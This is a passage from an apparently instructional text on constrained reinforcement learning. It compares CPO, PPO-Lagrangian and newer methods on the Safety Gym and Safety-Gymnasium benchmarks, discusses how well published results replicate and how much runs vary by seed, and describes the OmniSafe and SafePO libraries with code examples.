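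Sampling adds more error. The earlier agent, with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth, has a true average cost of 25. But the average over a batch of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 14, so CPO will often measure something like 11 or 39. In the first case it will take a step that increases the cost, and in the second it will give up reward unnecessarily. CPO also estimates the cost slope b from the same batch, using a value function that is itself an estimate.

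PPO-Lagrangian also has noisy measurements, but its running total lets it correct errors that always point in the same direction. Suppose every update leaves the cost 5 higher than CPO predicted. At a cost of 30, a CPO update that targets 25 ends at 30 again, and the next update repeats the error because CPO keeps no record of it. Under PPO-Lagrangian, if the cost stays at 30, λ rises after every batch until the cost comes down. This accumulation causes overshoot, but it also removes lasting errors, which is why engineers use integral control.

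This would explain why, in the 2019 experiments, CPO stayed over budget almost everywhere while the Lagrangian methods more or less met it. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for CPO's failure, but they inferred this from the results and did not measure the errors separately. They also left out the 2017 system's learned failure predictor, which helped to shape the cost, so the comparison is a fair test of CPO's update rule but not of everything in the original experiments.

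### Projection and first-order variants

Several later algorithms keep CPO's aim but change how they reach it.

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes a TRPO step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised cost limit. In the two-parameter example at a cost of 25, it would step to (0.6, 0.8) and then back to (0.6, 0), for a predicted reward gain of 1.8, compared with 3 for CPO.

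First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) begins with the ideal new probability for each action, whether or not the network can produce it. This is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with A_r − νA_c, where ν is an adjustable penalty weight like λ. FOCOPS then trains the network towards these probabilities with ordinary gradients.

Constrained Update Projection (CUP) improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the constraint set, much as PCPO does, but it uses ordinary gradient steps for both stages.

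OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists CPO and PCPO as second-order methods, meaning that they need the curvature matrix H, and FOCOPS and CUP as first-order methods, which don't. First-order methods are easier to program and need less computation per update. (The same page expands PCPO as "Proximal Constrained Policy Optimization", which could send a student to the wrong paper.)

### How well automatic penalties work

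Spoor and colleagues tested whether an automatic update saves the work of searching for λ. Their revised study compared the best fixed penalty, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update on eight tasks, four in navigation and four with a speed limit. They used cost limits of 10 and 25 for each navigation task, and 25 and 400 for each speed task. They ran each method ten times per setting, for 35 million steps per run. Including the search over fixed penalties, the study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

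Counting the average costs in their results over all 16 combinations of task and limit gives the following picture.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 9 | 2 |
| Gradient update | 12 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 | 6 |

The last column adds up to 15 because no method qualified on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25. The gradient update came first more often than a penalty chosen after 250 training runs and took a small fraction of the effort, which is a good reason to use it. But on PointCircle1 the fixed penalty earned a higher return at both limits, and on PointButton1 with a limit of 25 the gradient update exceeded the limit while the fixed penalty stayed within it. The largest difference in return was for the four-legged Ant robot with a limit of 25. The fixed penalty averaged a return of about −2,602, with enormous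 variation between runs, while the gradient update reached 3,387 but exceeded the limit by almost 3.

However, better fixed penalties were possible. Spoor and colleagues chose each fixed penalty from a smoothed curve of cost against λ, and the resulting cost was sometimes far from the target. On PointCircle1, the penalty meant to produce a cost of 25 produced 4.75. Some of the advantage of automatic updates therefore comes from using the budget more fully. In the original version of the study, Spoor and colleagues found that automatic updates matched the best fixed penalty on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others. They attributed this instead to the very different course training takes when the penalty changes along the way.

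The PID results are harder to interpret because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. They therefore did not test the derivative term, which is meant to anticipate violations. The gains they used are also very low. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the PID method ended with a cost of 27.47. An excess of about 17 adds only 0.0017 to the integral part of λ per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates of a full run, so the controller may have been too slow for that task. Spoor and colleagues described the setting as the one most commonly used in practice, so a student who accepts it could well get the same result.

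Individual runs can also exceed the limit even when their average cost is within it. On PointButton1 with a limit of 25, the PID method averaged a cost of 24.85 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.39, so several runs probably exceeded the limit. Students rarely have the computing time for ten runs. Spoor and colleagues asked whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which would be a simple precaution. They also considered keeping the best policy from any point in training instead of the last one. That helps if only the finished policy matters, but it doesn't reduce the harm the agent causes during training.

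### Why PPO-Lagrangian suits an exercise

A student can turn a working PPO program into PPO-Lagrangian with four additions: a record of the costs, a second value function, a line that combines the advantages, and a line that updates λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls these "relatively small code changes". The multiplier doesn't depend on the details of PPO. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page describes it as a separate module, which the library combines with six algorithms, including TRPO and SAC. CPO, however, requires code for the curvature matrix, a solver for the constrained step and a separate recovery case, and a mistake in any of them can look like the approximation error that CPO has even when implemented correctly.

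PPO-Lagrangian is also easy to check. With indicator costs and episodes of 1,000 steps, no agent can exceed a budget of 1,000, so λ should stay at zero and the program should behave exactly like PPO. With a budget of zero, λ should never fall. For budgets in between, the student can plot λ and the episode cost on one graph and see whether λ peaks after the cost does. If λ keeps falling while the agent is over budget, the update probably has the wrong sign.

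## What the benchmark runs found, and whether they replicate

A student whose PPO-Lagrangian passes these checks can compare its scores with published ones. The oldest come from a 2019 experiment by Ray and colleagues, who trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments. They ran each combination with three different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), for a total of 270 training runs. Each run took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, which adds up to about 10.8 billion.

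### The 2019 scores

These are the averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO, with settings that the researchers tuned by hand.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

On average, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return. Its final policies exceeded the cost limit by 2.6% as much as PPO's, and it took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training. CPO earned 78% of PPO's return, but had 59% of its excess cost and 65% of its unsafe steps. Under the 2019 ranking rule, the two Lagrangian methods therefore beat CPO, although each earned at most a third of PPO's return. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian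 has the lower cost rate.

The averages combine very different results for the three robots.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents hardly did the task. Their violations were tiny (0.021 and 0.019), but a robot that barely moves rarely hits hazards. PPO and TRPO learned to walk and collect high returns with the same body, so the difficulty lay in learning to walk and avoid hazards together. Perhaps the penalty rose before the robot could walk properly, and it learned to keep still instead. CPO, by contrast, exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, with about half the return.

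Crowded layouts were also hard. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2, and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153.

### The result that contradicted the CPO paper

The 2017 paper that introduced CPO had found that it kept to constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Achiam co-wrote both that paper and the Safety Gym paper, which reported the reverse. Ray and colleagues attributed the Safety Gym result to CPO's approximations and inferred that their environments were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO.

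CPO violates constraints more than the Lagrangian methods even without Doggo, the robot that accounts for about 60% of CPO's total violation. On Point and Car alone, CPO's average violation is 0.357, compared with 0.029 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. A difference that large across twelve environments is unlikely to come from chance variation between seeds, even with only three seeds per environment.

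But every run used the same code, so a mistake in the CPO implementation or one badly chosen setting could have affected all the environments in the same way, and more seeds would not have exposed it. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that small code-level refinements, which papers tend to treat as incidental, change how PPO and TRPO keep their updates small, making it difficult to compare algorithms rigorously.

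### The same algorithms in different code

Safety-Gymnasium (2023) compared its own library, Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), with OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms, all with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final cost as a multiple of that limit, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Task | CPO, SafePO | CPO, Starter Agents | CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, Starter Agents |
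|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| PointButton1 | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| CarButton1 | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The 2019 finding that CPO exceeds the limit replicates well, since CPO does so in all twelve of its entries. Whether Lagrangian methods roughly meet the limit, as was also found in 2019, depends on the implementation. PPO-Lagrangian stays within the limit on all four tasks in OpenAI's implementation but on only two in SafePO's.

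On PointGoal1, the ranking of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reverses between SafePO and OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents. In SafePO, CPO averaged about 27 unsafe steps per episode and PPO-Lagrangian about 38. In Safety Starter Agents, CPO averaged about 50 and PPO-Lagrangian about 19. A student's conclusion about which algorithm is safer would therefore depend on the library used. OpenAI's version of CPO averaged about as many unsafe steps on this task as SafePO's unconstrained PPO, which averaged 1.93 times the limit.

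Returns can differ even more. On a task where a humanoid robot must run without breaking a speed limit, CPO and both Lagrangian methods earned about 70% of PPO's return in SafePO, but between 5% and 7% in Safety Starter Agents.

The Safety-Gymnasium paper presents these numbers as evidence that SafePO equals or outperforms earlier code. That is fair for the humanoid but not for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, where SafePO had a lower return (0.47 against 0.66) and twice the cost. The published comparison does not show what caused the differences. SafePO's networks for Point and Car had two layers of 64 units and its batches contained 20,000 steps, whereas Ray and colleagues used 256 units and 30,000 steps. The comparison also lists averages without a measure of spread, so part of the disagreement may be chance.

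Implementations of the same algorithm also produce different results outside safety research. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 environments. Three of them performed better than humans in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

### Repeating the 2019 calculation

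Safety-Gymnasium's full results cover the nine level 1 tasks from the original suite, so we can apply the 2019 formulas to them and compare.

| Algorithm | Return, 2019 | Violation, 2019 | Return, 2023 | Violation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.30 | 0.095 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.62 | 0.085 |

The 2023 violations are probably a little too low, because they are calculated from averages over several runs, and a run below the limit can offset one above it. The Safety-Gymnasium team had also adjusted the Point and Car robots to make them wobble less. Even so, the 2019 and 2023 scores for TRPO-Lagrangian are remarkably close. The scores for CPO differ much more. The return of SafePO's version was about a third lower than that of the 2019 version, and its violation was almost nine tenths smaller. It therefore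 had about twice PPO-Lagrangian's return and a slightly smaller violation.

CPO's failure on Doggo did not recur either. In SafePO, CPO met the cost limit on all three level 1 Doggo tasks. On DoggoGoal1, it had the highest return of any algorithm within the limit, with a return of 12.7 and a cost of 12.4, although unconstrained PPO had a return of 43.1.

Other suites also compare CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian. In *GUARD*, the two performed almost equally when the Point robot had to avoid eight "ghosts", with returns of 26.5 and 26.3 and costs of 2.6 and 2.1. With a walking robot, CPO had a return of 60.1 and a cost of 9.2, which was hardly safer than unconstrained TRPO (63.2 and 9.9). TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 2.5, but its return was only 33.3. With a robot arm, CPO's return was more than seven times TRPO-Lagrangian's, and its cost was about twice as high. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses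 problems from operations research instead of robots, reports that both algorithms were among the most stable.

Recent papers again find CPO slightly over the cost limit on the PointGoal tasks. *KFCPO* (2025) reports that CPO had the highest return of the algorithms it compared but an average cost of 28.05. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports a cost on PointGoal1 of 31.0 for CPO and 19.7 for PPO-Lagrangian, and CPO again had the higher return.

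The best-supported version of the 2019 finding is therefore that CPO tends to get more reward than the Lagrangian methods on these tasks and to exceed the limit. The excess ranges from about a tenth of the limit to several times the limit, depending on the task and the program. The evidence that Lagrangian methods reliably stay within the limit is weaker, especially for PPO-Lagrangian.

### The speed-limit tasks

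Safety-Gymnasium added six tasks in which a robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost for every step it spends above a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium reports that PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, while its reward was only 45% lower.

The 98% cut in cost is only slightly more than the tasks required. PPO's average cost was about 30 times the limit, so any algorithm that met the limit on average had to cut the cost by almost 97%. Some loss of reward was also unavoidable, because an agent that obeys the speed limit can't earn the reward for going faster. With the four-legged Ant robot, seven of the eight constrained algorithms had returns between about 3,070 and 3,300, while PPO had about 5,900. Tasks on which nearly all the constrained algorithms score about the same are useful for finding mistakes in code but poor for ranking algorithms.

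The Safety-Gymnasium paper also claims that all the constrained algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the speed tasks. Four of the 48 individual results contradict this:

- TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit
- FOCOPS on Swimmer, at 1.30
- PPO-Lagrangian on Swimmer, at 1.11
- TRPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, at 1.01

The last is well within the noise, but the first averages about 60 unsafe steps against a limit of 25. The claim is true only if we average over the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian then averages 0.98 times the limit, because its low number of unsafe steps with Ant offsets its speeding with Humanoid. The 2019 violation score would not allow this offset.

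### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Ray and colleagues defined success on Safety Gym as achieving a higher return and a lower cost rate while still meeting the cost limit at the end of training. They doubted that standard algorithms could make much progress, because an algorithm that discards old experience has to keep having accidents to learn about them. They considered methods that reuse past experience or learn a model of the environment more promising.

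Latyshev and colleagues' method, SPOWL, is of this kind. It trains a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict what an action will lead to, including its reward and cost. At each step, SPOWL uses the model to plan three steps ahead and also gets an action from an ordinary policy. It takes the planned action only if that action's expected reward is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its expected cost is no higher. Otherwise it takes the policy's action. The table gives the return and then the cost after 5 million steps. TD-MPC2, the world-model method on which SPOWL builds, ignores costs.

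| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 |

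On PointGoal1, SPOWL lost almost no return and nearly eliminated the cost. It was also safer during training, with a cost rate of 0.0133, or about 13 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 27.5 for CPO. That still adds up to about 66,500 unsafe steps. Many of them presumably came early in training, when Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur. SPOWL's planning also takes more computation than running a policy alone.

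The DoggoGoal1 results are encouraging but overstate SPOWL's advantage. The standard algorithms had a twentieth of the training that Ray and colleagues gave them on this robot, so their returns of zero mainly show that they learn slowly. With SafePO's full 100 million steps, CPO reached 12.7. SPOWL's 19.0 is better and took far less experience, but it is less than half of what PPO reaches with full training and no constraint.

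*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, June 2026) reports strong results without a world model. Its method, UCP, extends SAC, an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. UCP differs from an ordinary Lagrangian method mainly in that the agent can observe how much cost it has already incurred in the episode, and the constraint applies to the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget b, E[max(0, episode cost − b)]. A cautious episode therefore can't compensate for a dangerous one. UCP trains with many budgets, so a user can change the budget afterwards without retraining.

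Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that UCP beat every method they compared it with on all sixteen navigation tasks and at least matched them on six speed-limit tasks. On CarGoal1, it had a return of 33.3 and a cost of 11.0. They cited 29.08 as the best earlier return they knew of within the cost limit, but SPOWL had already reached 31.3 at a cost of 1.0, so the improvement in return was smaller than it appeared.

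They also tested simplified versions of UCP on CarGoal1, with five seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed.

| Version | Return | Cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian constraint | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for a single budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The ordinary Lagrangian version performs best by the benchmark's usual standard. Its return is even higher than the 32.6 earned by SafePO's unconstrained PPO. Most of the progress on this task since 2019 therefore seems to come from better learning algorithms and tuning rather than a better way of handling the constraint. This fits the 2019 finding that simple Lagrangian methods are hard to beat. But the ordinary version exceeds the limit in almost three episodes out of ten. UCP's advantage is that it makes such episodes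 rarer and less severe, which the benchmark's average does not reflect.

### Which tasks remain hard

Level 2 is still far from solved. On CarGoal2, unconstrained PPO reached a return of 31.6 in SafePO's results at a cost of about 216, and the best algorithm within the cost limit reached 3.3. UCP raised this to 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. A version with separate constraints for hazards, touching vases and moving vases reached 14.2, still less than half of PPO's return, at a total cost of 12.5. This is a good reason for students to try the separate costs that the software provides, although one task is not much evidence.

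The Button tasks are also difficult, probably because the robot has to press one button while avoiding the others and moving gremlins. All the constrained algorithms in SafePO had returns below 1.5 on CarButton1, where PPO's return was 15.7. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two new algorithms on a CarButton task for 3 million steps. One had a return of 0.8 and a cost of 58.8, and the other met the cost limit with a return of −1.6. SPOWL did much better on PointButton1, but its return was still less than a third of unconstrained TD-MPC2's.

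### Comparing two algorithms on three seeds

Students often have time in a project to run each algorithm three times, as Ray and colleagues did in each environment. But Ray and colleagues drew their main conclusions from many environments, and a student may have only one.

Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and a student runs each of them three times. The six results, ranked from best to worst, can be divided between the two algorithms in 20 equally likely ways. In two of these, every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, so even the clearest possible result happens by chance one time in ten. With five runs each, it happens only one time in 126.

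Establishing that an algorithm meets the limit is just as hard. Spoor and colleagues' PID runs on PointButton1 had a standard deviation of 8.39. With that much variation, a 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 21 unsafe steps either side of the average, so a student whose three runs average 20 can't tell whether the algorithm satisfies a limit of 25. Ten runs would narrow the interval to about 6 either side.

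Noise can make published results misleading. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit on PointPush1 from 25 to 2, its average cost rose from 24.2 to 33.5. The reported spreads were 12.4 and 16.4, so the increase could easily be noise rather than evidence that a stricter limit made the agent less safe.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how random variation between runs can mislead comparisons in reinforcement learning generally. In a 2018 study, Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues later found that, on a standard set of video games, comparing averages from five runs per game made a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time. They recommended confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst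 quarters of the runs before averaging. Three runs on one task provide too little data for either to help much.

A student comparing two algorithms with time for twelve runs would learn more from six seeds per algorithm on one task than from three seeds per algorithm on each of two tasks. Both algorithms should come from the same library and use the same network size, batch size and number of steps. Plotting every run is better than plotting only the average. At the speed of Spoor and colleagues' experiments, twelve runs of 10 million steps would take about 80 core-hours, or roughly ten hours on an eight-core computer. If time remains, repeating the comparison in a second library would be more informative than adding seeds in the first. On PointGoal1, for example, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian rank in opposite orders in SafePO and OpenAI's code, which nobody could have discovered by running more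 seeds in SafePO alone.

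## Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and the other successors

OpenAI's own code has become harder for students to run over time. Safety Gym controls its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a Python package called mujoco-py. It needs a version of that package from October 2019, according to the README of its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The package's developers last changed it in November 2021, and building it requires particular versions of the GCC compiler. OpenAI tested Safety Gym on macOS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04, according to the Safety Gym README (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms), and both systems are now long out of date.

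The algorithms have a similar problem. Safety Starter Agents depends on TensorFlow 1, a version of Google's machine learning library that *OmniSafe* describes as deprecated for years. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests* lists open questions from users about a missing system library, Windows, and a file with the right package versions. In another open entry, one of OmniSafe's developers suggests the OmniSafe code base instead.

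OpenAI has marked both repositories as archived, with no updates expected. SourcePulse, an index of open-source projects, still listed Safety Gym that way in March 2026. A newer suite is easier to use for most purposes, but anyone who wants to check the 2019 scores exactly still needs the original code, because the successors changed the robots as well as the software.

### The rebuilt environments

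A group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. It calls MuJoCo directly instead of through mujoco-py, and students can install it with `pip install safety-gymnasium`. Safety-Gymnasium also reports rendering images about twice as fast as Safety Gym on a CPU, which helps on university servers that have no display.

Safety-Gymnasium keeps the Goal, Button and Push tasks and adds two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant. Its new tasks include Circle and several with speed limits. In Circle, the robot has to follow a circle without crossing a straight boundary that cuts through it. The best route follows the circle to the boundary, then runs along the boundary until it meets the circle again.

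Other tasks replace the lidar readings with camera images, with or without depth, and are set in places such as buildings and a racing circuit. The agent now has to work out which objects are dangerous, a problem that Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar removed. The simulator still computes the cost from its own record of the objects, so an agent that may not see a hazard coming always finds out that it has hit one, whereas a real robot might not.

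The multi-agent tasks divide control of one robot's body among several policies, or put several robots in the same scene. All the agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits, and a joint policy is feasible only if every agent stays within all of its own limits. Another set of tasks, with two robotic hands and a ball, runs on graphics processors.

The single command does not install the updated building and racing tasks or some of the multi-agent ones. These are in versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0, which, according to the README, were too large for PyPI, the service from which `pip` downloads packages, so users have to download them by hand. The README also warns that the suite does not work with Python 3.11.

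Two features are especially useful for teaching. If students add `Debug` to an environment's name, as in `SafetyCarGoal2Debug-v0`, they can drive the robot with the I, J, K and L keys. They can learn what the cost function counts more quickly by steering through hazards for a few minutes than by reading the code. Students can also build a new environment, usually in under 100 lines. The README's example defines a reward function, with a comment that the cost is calculated automatically because it depends on the objects in the scene. This is convenient, but a student who follows the example never has to write a cost function or decide what counts as harm.

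### Cost becomes a returned value

A program written for Safety Gym needs a change in the line that advances the environment:

```
# Safety Gym
obs, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
cost = info['cost']

# Safety-Gymnasium
obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

In 2019, a student could run an ordinary Gym algorithm on Safety Gym without noticing that the environment reported costs. Safety-Gymnasium returns six values, including the cost, while Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, returns five. An ordinary Gymnasium program therefore stops with an error, and the student has to give the cost a name or deliberately discard it. The algorithm can still ignore the cost, but the student will find it much harder to overlook.

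The old `done` has also become two values, `terminated` if the episode itself ended and `truncated` if time ran out. This affects the cost value function in PPO-Lagrangian. Suppose a robot is unsafe in one step out of forty and the discount factor is 0.99. When time runs out, the robot could have carried on, so its expected future cost is 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5. If the program treats the time limit as termination, it trains the cost value network towards 0 instead.

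The example in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* adds up reward and cost in separate totals, which is what a student needs for checking a budget. But anyone who copies it should make three changes:

- Choose a level 1 environment. The example uses `SafetyPointCircle0-v0`, and level 0 has nothing to avoid, so the total cost stays at zero.
- Reset both totals when an episode ends. Otherwise, the costs of two episodes count against a budget meant for one.
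- Move `env.close()` out of the loop, where it closes the environment after the first step.

Safety-Gymnasium is incompatible with standard Gymnasium add-ons, such as those that rescale observations, because it returns six values. The developers therefore supply converters in both directions, as well as versions of each environment with `Gymnasium` in the name, which return five values and put the cost back in `info`. They also had to fix an add-on early on that restarted episodes automatically but had no place for the cost, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*.

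Not all other projects have followed this convention. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation for the driving simulator MetaDrive, describes a step function that returns five values, with the cost inside `info`. PowerZoo, a set of power-grid environments, offers a wrapper for each convention. Its example sets the cost threshold to 25, the value used in Safety Gym.

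### Two libraries of algorithms

The Peking University group also wrote two replacements for Safety Starter Agents. SafePO, released with the environments, has 16 algorithms, including several for multi-agent tasks, with the code for each in its own file. A student can read PPO-Lagrangian from top to bottom, much as in Spinning Up. But code that the algorithms have in common is repeated, so correcting it may mean editing many files.

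Unlike SafePO's algorithms, OmniSafe's inherit most of their code from simpler ones, so the file for PPO-Lagrangian mainly contains what differs from PPO. Readers who know the parent algorithm can quickly see what the constraint adds, but others have to follow the code through several files. SafePO is probably better for a first reading, and OmniSafe for running many comparisons.

The table of algorithms in OmniSafe's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, has 32 entries. Besides the Lagrangian methods and the CPO family, the entries include algorithms that learn a model of the environment and others that learn from recorded data. The appendix of the *OmniSafe* preprint lists two model-based methods, LA-MBDA and SMBPO, as implemented, but their boxes in the README are unticked.

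Users can run an algorithm from a preset file, from settings in their own program or from the command line. A shortened version of the example with custom settings looks like this:

```
custom_cfgs = {
    'train_cfgs': {'total_steps': 10000000},
    'algo_cfgs': {'steps_per_epoch': 20000},
}
agent = omnisafe.Agent('CPO', 'SafetyPointGoal1-v0',
                       custom_cfgs=custom_cfgs)
agent.learn()
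```

It trains CPO on 500 batches of 20,000 steps. The full example also sets the number of parallel processes and the logging tools, but not the cost budget, which again comes from the preset file.

### OmniSafe's documentation as a textbook

The developers also wrote a tutorial for OmniSafe, because they thought that inconsistent notation and missing code made constrained algorithms hard to learn. The contents list in OmniSafe's documentation has these chapters:

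- *Mathematical theory:* notation, vectors and matrices, and Lagrange duality
- *Ordinary algorithms:* TRPO and PPO
- *Constrained algorithms:* CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and Lagrangian methods

Reference pages follow for the code itself, including the buffer that stores experience, the logger and the Lagrange multiplier.

OmniSafe's introduction directs readers who know only basic linear algebra and probability to the mathematics chapters. Those who already know reinforcement learning can start with the constrained algorithms. Blue boxes contain theorems and proofs, and green ones show how to implement the result. The introduction demonstrates the format with a theorem about two policies, π and π′, which places the difference in their returns between two bounds:

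L / (1 − γ) ± 2γε / (1 − γ)² × D.

L estimates the change in return from data that the old policy collected. D is the average *total variation distance* between the two policies, which measures how differently they choose actions, and ε is the largest possible error in any state.

This theorem leads to the CPO guarantee from the second section. Since it holds for costs as well as rewards, its upper bound gives

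J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + E[ratio × A_c] / (1 − γ) + 2γε / (1 − γ)² × D.

CPO's two conditions keep the first two terms on the right within the budget d and keep the average KL divergence below δ. By Pinsker's inequality, D is then at most √(δ/2). Twice √(δ/2) is √(2δ), so the last term is at most √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)², which is the excess the guarantee allows. Students who work through these steps can see that the possible excess comes entirely from the distance between the two policies, so smaller updates make the guarantee tighter.

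After the theorem, the introduction shows three ways to run CPO on PointGoal1 and includes a note that readers needn't worry if they don't understand the theory yet. A novice can therefore start training an agent on the first day and learn the derivation later. The group also provides notebooks that run in a browser through Google Colab, including two about building custom environments.

OmniSafe's chapter on the multiplier, *Lagrangian Methods*, also starts from the CMDP and turns it into an unconstrained problem. The quick facts at the top of the chapter include the claim that the method "turns unsafe algorithm to a safe one," which is too strong given how often PPO-Lagrangian exceeds its limit in the benchmark results.

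OmniSafe's tutorial starts with more basic mathematics than Spinning Up and goes further into constraints. Spinning Up is better for learning how to do research, because it includes exercises and an essay on becoming a researcher, and OmniSafe's tutorial has neither. Spinning Up's code is also easier to follow. A student could get most of the benefits of both by reading OmniSafe's derivations alongside SafePO's single-file implementations.

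The student learns to prove how far a policy's cost can exceed the budget d. Judging by their titles, none of the chapters covers choosing d, writing a cost function or measuring harm during training.

### Budgets for a single episode

OmniSafe also includes three formulations that apply the budget within each episode instead of to the average over episodes. Each is available with both PPO and TRPO.

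With *early termination*, an episode stops when its accumulated cost reaches the limit. The agent then loses any reward it could still have earned, so ordinary PPO can train it to avoid costs without a multiplier. For the erratic agent from the section on budgets, the one episode in ten with a cost of 250 would stop after 25 unsafe steps.

Stopping an episode works as a punishment only if continuing is worthwhile. The storeroom robot from the first section earns −1 per step and 50 for reaching the charger. If it needs 60 steps to get there, its return is −10. If touching people for its first three steps ends the episode, its return is −3, so it will learn to touch them. A designer can prevent this by adding a penalty for termination, but then has to choose its size. The problem is smaller in Safety Gym's Goal task, because progress towards the goal earns positive reward.

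*Sauté* adds the remaining fraction of the cost budget to the agent's observations. In its simplest form, this fraction starts at 1 and falls at each step by that step's cost divided by the budget d, so after 10 unsafe steps with a budget of 25 it is 0.6. Once it reaches zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward for the rest of the episode. Because the agent observes its remaining budget, it can take a short cut early and then become careful, whereas an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent acts the same way whether its accumulated cost is 0 or 24.

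*Simmer* builds on Sauté by changing the budget during training. The budget might start at 5 and rise to 25 as the agent improves, so that the strictest limit applies when the agent is least trained. However, an agent that has not yet learned what causes costs will still exceed a budget of 5. OmniSafe's version adjusts the budget with a PID controller, like the one Stooke and colleagues used for the multiplier.

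In OmniSafe, a component called an *adapter* passes information from the environment to the learning algorithm. The standard adapter passes on observations, rewards and costs for a CMDP. As *OmniSafe* explains, a researcher can switch to Sauté by replacing this adapter, with very few other changes to the code. The replacement supplies the extra observation and the altered reward, and PPO learns from them as it would in any other environment. A student doesn't even have to handle the adapter, because the algorithm's name selects it:

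```
omnisafe.Agent('PPOLag', env_id)
omnisafe.Agent('PPOEarlyTerminated', env_id)
omnisafe.Agent('PPOSaute', env_id)
omnisafe.Agent('PPOSimmerPID', env_id)
```

This makes it easy to compare definitions of safety, but total costs can be misleading when episodes differ in length. A robot that is unsafe in one step out of twenty has a cost of 50 over 1,000 steps, but only 25 if early termination stops it at step 500. A student should also compare the cost per step, as with the hopping robot that can fall over.

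### Suites with other designs

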